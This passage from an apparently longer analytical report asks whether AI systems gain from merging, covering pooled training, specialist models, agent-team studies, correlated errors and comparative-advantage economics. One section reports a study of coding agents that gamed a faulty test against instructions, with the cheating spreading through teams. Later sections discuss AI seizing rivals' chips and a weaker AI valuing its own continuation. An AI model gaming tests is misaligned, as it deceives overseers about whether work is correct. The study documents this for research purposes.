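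Customers may also object to pooled learning. A drug company that uses an AI system to find a promising compound won't want the system to pass the discovery to copies that work for competitors. Federated averaging lets the company keep its raw data private, but may not protect the advantage that the data gave it. An AI developer with a million copies at work may therefore be allowed to learn from only some of them.

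### Pooling among rivals

Pooled learning does not require a single agent. Rivals can sell data to one another, learn from one another's published weights, or train a model together and then use it for different purposes.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint run in which 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. Participants could join or leave at any time. Each held only one section of the model, to keep any single party from having all the weights. The system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional data center. It still depended partly on its organizer, Pluralis Research, which hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its progress.

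Joint training needs safeguards against participants who contribute nothing. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator tested participants' changes and rewarded those that improved the model. Participants also lost points if their changes helped more on random data than on the data assigned to them, which suggested that they had copied someone else's work. The team published the finished model, which scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B.

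That standard of comparison is old, and Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. These projects show that separate owners can pool learning, but not that they can match a leading developer.

Much of the loss in efficiency comes from slow connections, which a single owner with scattered data centers would also face. With separate owners, contributions also have to be checked, and rivals withhold data. If the two drug laboratories had one owner, they would have less reason to hide data from each other, but their systems could remain separate.

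## Specialist models and teams of AI agents

A developer can train copies of one model into different specialists, or put many copies to work on one task as a team. Specialists would give AI systems something to trade. If teams kept improving as they grew, that would support the second premise of the argument for merger, which is that the gain from joining keeps growing with size.

### Ways to make a specialist

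Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, such as records of drug tests. It changes the model's weights, so a developer who fine-tunes a model for ten jobs must store ten complete models.

An adapter leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. A common kind adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. Thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1 percent as many. One machine can hold the shared model and switch adapters between requests.

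A router is a program that sends each request to the model that seems best suited to it. When the models have different owners, the router works like a broker in a market for specialists.

A mixture-of-experts network puts the router inside a single model. Some of its layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. If x is the input to the layer, the output is

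Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x)

where the sum covers the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is how heavily the router counts it. A layer with 64 equal experts that uses two per token does about a thirty-second of the expert computation it would do if it used them all. The experts usually train together toward one objective, and an expert need not correspond to a subject such as chemistry. This is a division of labor inside one system, but not a merger, because the experts were never independent.

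### Do specialists beat generalists?

People specialize partly because learning takes years. A surgeon who also trained as a tax lawyer would have less time for either profession. A large model can learn both, and what it learns about one subject may help it with another. There is more reason to specialize small models, since they have fewer weights to store what they learn.

The main argument for using small specialist models in agent systems is that they cost less. Many of an agent's steps are routine, such as filling in a form, and may not need a frontier model. Suppose a job has 100 steps, 80 of them routine, and that a large model costs 1 cent per step and a small specialist 0.1 cents. The job costs $1.00 if the large model does every step and $0.28 if the specialist does the routine ones.

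The saving depends on how often the specialist fails. Suppose one error ruins the job and the agent has to start again, while the large model makes no errors. If the specialist errs on 1 percent of its steps, it completes all 80 steps without an error about 45 percent of the time, so each finished job costs about $0.63. At an error rate of 2 percent, it succeeds about 20 percent of the time, and a finished job costs $1.41, which is more than using the large model throughout.

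A specialist model also needs enough work to repay the cost of making it, which is an example of Adam Smith's point that the extent of the market limits the division of labor. If fine-tuning costs $50,000 and saves 1 cent per request, it pays for itself after five million requests. There is an added risk that a better general model may appear before then.

Small models can compete on price. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of ten agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, with single agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the best of the small-model teams won on four of eight tasks. On one that involved formalizing a mathematical proof, eight teams scored 52.0 out of 100, compared with 47.9 for the five GPT-5.6-sol agents. But neither model was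 a specialist, so the result supports buying many cheap attempts rather than training models for particular jobs.

Mixing models of different strengths doesn't reliably help either. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Mixed teams with a manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. In the managed teams, strong workers mattered more than a strong manager. These models differed in general ability, though, not in expertise. A drug-design model and a drug-testing model that each knew things the other didn't might gain more from working together.

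### A team that spent more

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a well-known example of a large gain from using a team of agents. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided research questions among helper agents running Claude Sonnet 4. The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal test. When asked to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched one item at a time and failed to find them.

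The team, whose agents all worked for one controller, also used far more computation. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's usual number. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance on a related browsing test. The 90.2 percent gain therefore combines the benefit of dividing the work with the benefit of using more computation. Anthropic also described such teams as a poor fit for work with many dependencies between its parts.

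### Six kinds of work

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving teams and single agents the same total step limit, which left each team member with fewer steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The table shows the share of tasks completed by one agent, by a team whose members worked separately, and by a team with a manager.

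| Task | One agent | Separate members | Managed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

They also tested teams of equals that debated their answers, and teams that combined a manager with discussion among the workers. Debate gave the best results in web research (35 percent) and office tasks (66 percent). Across all benchmarks and team structures, teams did on average 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

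Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and regulations while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, and none has to wait for the others. A single agent with the same number of steps tended to search in one direction after another and did not search widely enough.

Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in sequence. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A managed team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, even though looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages to coordinate these three steps.

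Errors can also accumulate more easily in sequential work, because information the next agent needs can be lost at each handover. Parallel work needs fewer handovers, and a mistake in one branch doesn't necessarily affect the others.

The members that worked separately did badly partly because a program joined their answers together without a vote or any check for mistakes. The study's measure of extra token use is hard to interpret, because the paper describes teams as using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent but also says that total tokens were matched. Those ratios are in fact ratios of turns taken, which rose from 7.2 for one agent to 44.3 for the most elaborate teams.

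Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to worsen results where one agent already completes more than about 45 percent of tasks, because there is less left to gain. Most rows of the table fit this threshold. However, the statistical term behind it is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the results coming from only six benchmarks, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

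### Equal budgets

A fair test of teamwork compares a team with the best use of the same resources without teamwork. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and several kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, the units of text a model writes while working out an answer. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. The researchers counted two systems as tied if their confidence intervals overlapped. With 500 tokens, the differences were small. The single agent's average accuracy was 39.0 percent, compared with 38.0 percent for debate and 37.6 percent for agents working in sequence.

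They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the material it summarizes. A single agent that uses its material perfectly therefore has no need of messages. Real models overlook things in long documents, so a team that filters the material well can still do better.

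The theorem also assumes that one agent can see everything the team can. When each agent holds different evidence, messages can tell an agent something new. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) tested this case with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. All five saw evidence that favored a wrong answer, and each also saw part of the evidence for the right one. After debating, they answered correctly 18 percent of the time, worse than guessing among the four choices. A single copy with all the evidence got 92.5 percent right and used about a thirtieth as many tokens. The debaters rarely passed on everything they knew, though stronger models would probably share more.

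Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalyzed nine published studies of agent teams. Many compared a team with a single attempt by one agent, which gives the team credit for making more attempts. In results from Choi and colleagues, for example, a single attempt averaged 67.0 percent and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5 percent. A simple majority vote among five separate attempts averaged 74.7 percent, so debating lowered accuracy compared with voting alone. Across the studies, teams averaged 4.2 percentage points below baselines with matched resources, such as majority votes, and did no better than them in 74 percent of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams. The nine also include the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, so the reanalysis isn't separate confirmation of their results.

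Whether several agents do better than one also depends on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) compared two ways of writing programs along with proofs that they are correct. Gemini 3 did better when the work was divided into subgoals for several agents, while GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better when one agent continued step by step.

### How large should a team be?

Wang and colleagues studied larger teams on 12 difficult tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics chips and finding a way to exploit a browser flaw. An automatic scorer graded every attempt, and only the best one counted. Each agent worked for 12 hours. The agents in a team were copies of one model. They shared a forum and had no manager or assigned roles.

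Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. On those four tasks, a single team scored lower with 100 members than with 64.

A simple model explains why an intermediate size can be best. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent tries is

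μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is 0 for one try, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, one agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of 100 agents should then score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. That is a predicted advantage of 13 percent, and the measured advantage was 17 percent. One team of 100 gets a single try, so it gains nothing from luck and has to rely on a higher average.

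Sharing raises the average because members build on one another's discoveries, but it also makes them more alike. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team catch up with its best member but can lead a large team to abandon other approaches too soon.

In these experiments, teams with a manager scored lower than both leaderless teams and separate agents on the three tasks reported. The manager assigned all the work, and the other agents could communicate only through it. Kim and colleagues, however, found managers very useful in financial analysis, so a manager's value probably depends on whether the job splits into parts that an outsider can identify in advance.

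The decline beyond 64 agents is less certain than the benefit of small teams, because the researchers ran only one to five teams of each large size. In the largest teams, the forum's index also showed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have supported a larger team. The results apply only where a scorer can pick out the best attempt. Within these limits, they count against the second premise, because working together helped groups of ten, but the best way to use more agents was usually to add more groups.

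Other studies find diminishing returns. In tests by Kim and colleagues with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Token use measures the resources the teams used rather than their output, and the total kept rising as teams grew. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve to the performance of AI research agents as their number and working time increase. The curve flattens, but the researchers chose a formula that always flattens.

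Extra computation can be used to run more agents or to run one agent for longer. In the network task, doubling one agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, which uses the same total agent time, gained 5.4 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) similarly finds that an agent's progress eventually slows so much that starting again works better than continuing. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models generally gain less from splitting computation among separate attempts, because they make better use of one long attempt. If that trend continues, the advantage of many agents over one may shrink for a given task.

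### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most striking result from a large team is a mathematical proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working in parallel, proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The work took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model.

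The result shows that a very large team can solve a problem that had been open for about 90 years. It doesn't by itself measure the return per agent, because OpenAI did not report giving the same problem to 1,000 agents or to 100, and because other things changed during the run. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems, gave them a new solution to the related Euler equations, and replaced the model with a better-trained version.

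Nearly 100 agents produced the Euler solution in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. By comparison, 10,000 agents working for the full 88 hours would have used 880,000. A major result therefore did not require thousands of agents, though the comparison doesn't show that the smaller group was more efficient, because the problems differ in difficulty.

The agents ran on one internal model and worked for one company, OpenAI, which could redirect them at will. OpenAI divided the agents working on all its problems into groups of different sizes, and agents within a group could communicate with one another. The roughly 10,000 agents behind the proof formed a single group. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. Running several groups at once resembles the arrangement that worked best for Wang and colleagues. But the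 successful group was about a thousand times as large as their teams of ten, so size alone does not prevent a team from succeeding.

### Errors in common

Adding agents helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each get 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4 percent of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the vote is still wrong 20 percent of the time.

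Most real cases lie in between. Suppose 10 percent of questions mislead every model, and each model independently gets one in nine of the remaining questions wrong, so its total error rate is again 20 percent. A majority vote of three models is then wrong about 13 percent of the time. Even a million voters would be wrong about 10 percent of the time, because they all fail on the misleading questions.

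Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistakes, but separate models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher among more accurate models, so models' mistakes may be becoming more alike as the models improve. Keeping AI systems under separate owners therefore preserves less variety than it would if each owner's models made mistakes independently.

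Discussion can make copies of a model more likely to agree on a wrong answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's study, five copies that debated general knowledge questions were unanimous and wrong 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for five separate attempts by the same model. A user who trusted unanimous answers would have been misled much more often by the debate.

### How cheating spreads

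Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one test for each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

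In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

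Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who saw them went on to cheat. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially when nobody had yet accepted a cheat.

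Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted correct code. Of the remaining agents, 44 percent cheated if they had a cheating neighbor, compared with 2 percent if they had none. The share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

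These networks consisted of copies of one model run by one experimenter, and the weakness was far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A network of different models might contain agents that do not pass a cheat on, though Vaid did not test such a network. Separate ownership would not be enough to stop the spread, because agents picked up the cheat by reading one another's work, which trading partners may also need to do.

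## Comparative advantage among AI systems of unequal ability

The theory of comparative advantage implies that two AI systems can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Trade could therefore give separate systems some of the gains claimed for merger. With AI, however, the owner of the weaker system can instead delete it and run the stronger one in its place.

### Ricardo's cloth and wine

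The economist David Ricardo set out the argument in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of an 1817 book. In his example, an amount of cloth that takes 100 men a year to make in England takes 90 men in Portugal, and an amount of wine that takes 120 men a year in England takes 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labor for both, yet it gains by making only wine and buying its cloth from England.

Suppose England and Portugal each want one unit of cloth and one of wine. Without trade, England needs 220 years of labor and Portugal 170, for a total of 390. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, the total falls to 360. When they swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, England saves 20 years of labor and Portugal saves 10.

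England and Portugal both gain from trade because their opportunity costs differ. The labor that makes a unit of wine could make 1.2 units of cloth in England but only about 0.9 in Portugal. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth for each unit of wine, so it has the comparative advantage in wine and England has it in cloth.

The example assumes that workers can switch between making the two goods, that output per worker doesn't depend on scale, that shipping costs little and that either country can refuse to trade. It also assumes that capital and workers stay in their own country. Ricardo acknowledged that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better if the English cloth industry moved to Portugal. If English workers became as productive there as the Portuguese, the same goods would take 340 years of labor, 20 fewer than with trade.

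Ricardo gave two reasons why capital and labor rarely moved abroad. Owners feared for capital they could not watch over, and most people disliked leaving home to live under a strange government and new laws. An AI model has no such ties, and its owner can send a copy abroad in minutes.

### Two systems and 200 chip-hours

Suppose system A can write 10 proofs or 20 reports in a chip-hour (one hour on one chip), and system B can write 2 proofs or 10 reports in the same time. The systems have different owners, each with 100 chip-hours.

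| Arrangement | Proofs | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| No trade, and each system splits its time evenly | 600 | 1,500 |
| B makes only reports, and the owners trade | 750 | 1,500 |
| A runs on all the chips | 1,250 | 1,500 |

A is better at both tasks, but it gives up half a proof for each report it makes, while B gives up only a fifth of a proof. B therefore has the comparative advantage in reports. If B makes 1,000 reports, A can make the other 500 in 25 chip-hours and spend the remaining 75 on proofs. Trade adds 150 proofs without reducing the number of reports.

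The owners can share this gain. B's owner could keep 500 reports, as before, and trade the other 500 to A's owner for proofs. Any amount between 100 and 250 proofs leaves both better off. If they trade for 200 proofs, B's owner has 200 proofs instead of 100, and A's owner has 550 instead of 500.

If A runs on B's chips too, it can make all 1,500 reports in 75 chip-hours and use the other 125 for proofs. B then makes nothing, but its owner can still profit by renting out the chips. If the rent is 450 proofs and 500 reports, A's owner keeps 800 proofs and 1,000 reports. Each owner has 250 more proofs than under the trade in reports.

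A and B produce more by trading than by working in isolation whenever their opportunity costs differ. Replacing B with A on B's chips produces even more if A can also make more of B's specialty per chip-hour than B can. On one of B's chips, A can make B's hourly output of 10 reports in half an hour, then make 5 proofs in the other half. Over 100 chip-hours, this adds 500 proofs, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

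### Chip owners and model owners

When better models replace weaker ones, the trade that remains is between those who own chips and those who own the better models. SpaceX, for example, makes the Grok models and rents chips to their competitors. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, reports that Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that it restricted customers' use at busy hours. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from xAI, the AI company that SpaceX had absorbed in February.

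One data center, Colossus 1, rents for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies.

SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 partly because of its hardware, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Bloomberg, so the rental doesn't show that SpaceX considered Grok the weaker model. SpaceX had planned to train models on Colossus 1 together with two data centers more than 10 miles away, but the connections were slow. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of chips, and in a joint training run the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. SpaceX decided that renting out the site was worth more than fixing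 these problems, and kept its newer data centers for its own models.

The deal also shows that a tenant's position can be insecure. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company might need the capacity back and could end the agreement early with enough notice. By July, Musk had promised never to cut off Anthropic's access, according to iMasters' *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026). A model owner that relies on such a promise has a reason to buy its own chips.

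### Why people differ from a weaker AI

Much of the debate about comparative advantage and AI concerns whether people will still have work when AI is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that they may. Suppose some amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. The human should still see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

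This works because the human doctor doesn't use compute. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly notes that people are limited by time and AI by compute. If the doctor were a weaker AI that needed as much compute as the stronger one, the appointment would use compute that could produce $2,000 elsewhere, so the owner would do better to replace it.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) state in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a weaker party keeps a comparative advantage only if its work doesn't consume the resource that limits the stronger party. An AI can copy itself, so its limit is more likely to be chips or energy than time. If it is short of chips, it may gain by paying people to maintain its servers. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it will prefer to do the work itself. A weaker AI needs both chips and energy, so it competes with the stronger AI in either case.

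Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, puts a price on human work in such an economy. The model assumes that AI can do every valuable job if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Wages then converge to

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

where the second term refers to whichever of the worker's tasks would take the most compute. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 3 chip-hours and a chip-hour costs $2, the wage is $6 an hour. Nobody would pay more, because the AI could do the job for $6. People who do work that nobody has automated earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to automate it.

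The same reasoning explains why B isn't worth running on chips that A could use. In one chip-hour, B makes 10 reports, which A could make in half a chip-hour. B's work is therefore worth half a chip-hour, but running B uses a whole one. A person whose work saved half a chip-hour would earn the value of that half chip-hour without using any chips.

Restrepo also considers why the growth of AI seems to overturn Ricardo's conclusion that partners should specialize. If AI did some essential jobs and people did the rest, the AI's output would keep growing while the people's stayed fixed. The economy would run short of what people made, so the AI would have to make that too. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which a country much larger than its partner may have to produce both goods.

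Suppose customers want two reports for every proof. With 100 chip-hours each, A and B make 750 proofs and 1,500 reports, and B writes two thirds of the reports. If A's supply grows to 10,000 chip-hours while B's stays at 100, they can make 50,250 proofs and 100,500 reports, of which B writes about 1 percent. Trade with B still helps, but A's owner would lose little if it stopped.

Restrepo finds that once AI can do every job, total wages would be at least as high as before, though workers would receive a falling share of income. This assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI also bids for land and energy, people may end up worse off. B already faces this kind of competition, because A can bid for the chips B runs on.

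### Conditions for continued trade

A can come to run on B's chips in four ways. B's owner can copy A without permission, A's owner can buy or rent the chips, B's owner can license A, or A's owner can seize the chips. The table shows how various conditions affect each route.

| Condition | Copying | Purchase or rental | Licensing | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips cannot change hands | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
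| Chips run A badly | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| Only B's owner has vital data | Open | Open if the data come too | Open | Open if the data come too |
| A's weights are secret | Closed | Open | Risky | Open |
| Property is secure | Closed | Easier | Easier | Closed |
| Transaction costs are low | Open | Easier | Easier | Less tempting |

Keeping the chips in one place is not enough. Colossus 1 is still in Memphis, but Anthropic can use it from anywhere. Even a law against selling or renting chips to foreigners would not stop B's owner from licensing A and running it at home.

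Specialized chips are a stronger barrier. Suppose A runs on B's chips at 40 percent of its usual speed. If A replaced B, the 200 chip-hours would yield the 1,500 reports and 650 proofs, 100 fewer proofs than with trade. The two arrangements would produce the same output if A ran at half speed. This barrier may be temporary, since A's owner can adapt the software and B's owner will eventually have to replace the chips.

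Exclusive data can make B better than A at B's specialty. If a hospital's records let B write 25 reports per chip-hour, while A can write only 20 without them, replacing B with A would reduce the number of reports. But the advantage belongs to whoever controls the records. B's owner could license A and give it the same records, and A might then write more reports than B.

A system with more tools isn't necessarily better at every task. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), AI agents bid in auctions for the right to work on financial research. Specialists with fewer tools kept winning auctions even though they competed with a generalist that had access to all four. The paper attributes this to the generalist's instructions, which had to cover so many requirements that they became broad and cautious. This supports the view that specialists can survive competition from a generalist, but it doesn't show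 that they need separate owners, because one owner could copy every specialist's instructions and run them all.

If A's weights are secret, B's owner can't copy A directly but may be able to distill a system close to it. Ricardo described a similar threat to trade, in which England discovers a better way to make wine and no longer needs Portugal's. Licensing A is also risky if its weights must stay secret, because they are harder to protect on another company's machines. A's owner can still buy B's chips, run A on them and guard them itself.

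Secure property rights rule out theft of the weights or the chips, and they protect B's owner, who can demand payment. They do not protect B, and they can speed up its replacement by making purchases and licenses safer.

Low transaction costs similarly make it cheaper both to trade reports and to rent chips. In the example, replacement yields 5 more proofs per chip-hour than trade. B therefore survives only if the transaction costs of a rental or license exceed those of selling reports by at least 5 proofs per chip-hour.

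Handing work back and forth can also prevent trade. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that a worker with a comparative advantage in one step of a job may still not do it, because if an AI performs the steps before and after, letting the AI do the whole sequence can be cheaper. A could take over B's reports for the same reason if each report had to draw on A's proofs and lead to further proofs.

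### The horse objection

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but engines replaced most of them. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observed that there was always some wage at which they could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of horses to argue that comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone's survival. The arithmetic shows how to get the most from existing workers, assuming they will continue to exist. It leaves out the possibility that the resources supporting them would produce more if used elsewhere.

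Smith accepts that this is the most worrying limit of the argument for human jobs. Food for horses was getting cheaper, but horses also needed stables on expensive city land and people to look after them, and owners found better uses for that land and labor. Smith thinks people could be displaced in the same way if AI took most of the energy and land, so he favors some limits on data centers. Governments have strong reasons to protect people like this, but little reason to reserve chips for an obsolete model.

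*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that the theory never applied to horses because Ricardo compares trade with self-sufficiency, so each partner must be free to refuse trade and live on its own. Horses had no such freedom. Their owners did the trading, and they could sell a horse and buy a car.

B is like the horse in that its owner decides whether it runs. Salib and Goldstein propose giving future AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, which would let a system like B own its chips. But if B wanted only proofs and reports, it would still do best to rent the chips to A and stop running. B would have a reason to refuse if it valued continuing to run, or if it doubted that A would keep paying after B shut down.

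A stronger system might not trade with a weaker one at all. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* describes an economy of two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. The paper proves that if every buyer gets more from anything the agents sell than from anything the humans sell, there is an equilibrium in which the agents trade only with each other and the humans do the same. Such a split can therefore last, but the proof doesn't show that it must happen. It would leave the humans with whatever they already owned.

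### Taking instead of trading

A stronger party may be able to take what it would otherwise buy. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could gain from trading with the people living there but gain more by taking their land. The reply about horses accepts this point and adds that a conqueror may take people's labor as well as their land, so the productivity of the conquered does not protect them.

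Salib and Goldstein argue that steady trade can make attacking a worse choice than continuing to trade. In their game, humans and an AI can each attack or trade. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each round of honest trade gives both sides 3, and the game continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

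The result depends on how much the players discount later gains, meaning how much less they value them than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that it would generally just increase the number of rounds required. But if each round is worth less than 99.94 percent of the one before, the total from trade never reaches 5,000, however long the game lasts.

It also depends on what the attacker loses. An AI that destroys the people it trades with loses their future work, but if A's owner seizes B's chips, the chips keep working. In the rental example, seizure would save 450 proofs and 500 reports in every period, so a longer future makes it more attractive.

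Strong parties often choose to trade even when they could take what they want by force. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib points out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without meeting serious military resistance. It usually prefers to buy coffee because conquest has drawbacks and trade can continue indefinitely. Trading for chips could likewise be better than seizing them, since they are easy to damage in a fight. A company that seized a rival's data center would also face courts and police, and other owners might refuse to deal with it.

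Salib concedes that trade can also fail because explaining a task to a person might take an AI more effort than the work is worth, or because wages could fall below what people need to live. Trade also offers less protection if both sides can foresee when it will end. Each side then expects an attack at that point and has a reason to strike first, so the conflict can start immediately.

B's owner is safest when the chips are worth more with that owner's cooperation than without it. Someone who merely owns a building full of chips is replaceable once a stronger party controls the building. A company that supplies the chips with power, repairs them and builds new data centers makes an ongoing contribution that a stronger party would lose by driving it out.

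## Coordination costs and the choice between one organization and many

Trading partners have to find each other, agree on a price and check each other's work. A single organization avoids some of these costs but has to manage everyone inside it. Economists use this comparison to explain the size of firms. It also matters to the argument for merger, which relies on the premises that trade cannot capture the gain and that internal costs do not exceed it.

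### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why managers direct any work at all when prices could do it. In a market, workers move to another industry when it pays more, but inside a firm they move to another department because a manager tells them to.

Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. Buyers must find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within limits. This helps most when the employer can't yet say what work it will need. A laboratory, for example, can hire a tester in January without knowing which compounds it will want to test in June. Coase thought the division of labor alone doesn't explain firms, because prices can coordinate specialists too.

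Management also has costs, which is why one firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm takes on more work, each additional task tends to cost more to manage, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and machines. Both problems grow when the tasks are very different or far apart. A firm therefore expands until managing one more task would cost as much as buying the result from someone else.

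Suppose buying any service involves $50 of transaction costs. Managing the first service a firm brings in-house costs $10, the second $20, the third $30 and so on. The firm saves money by bringing the first four in-house, breaks even on the fifth and buys the rest.

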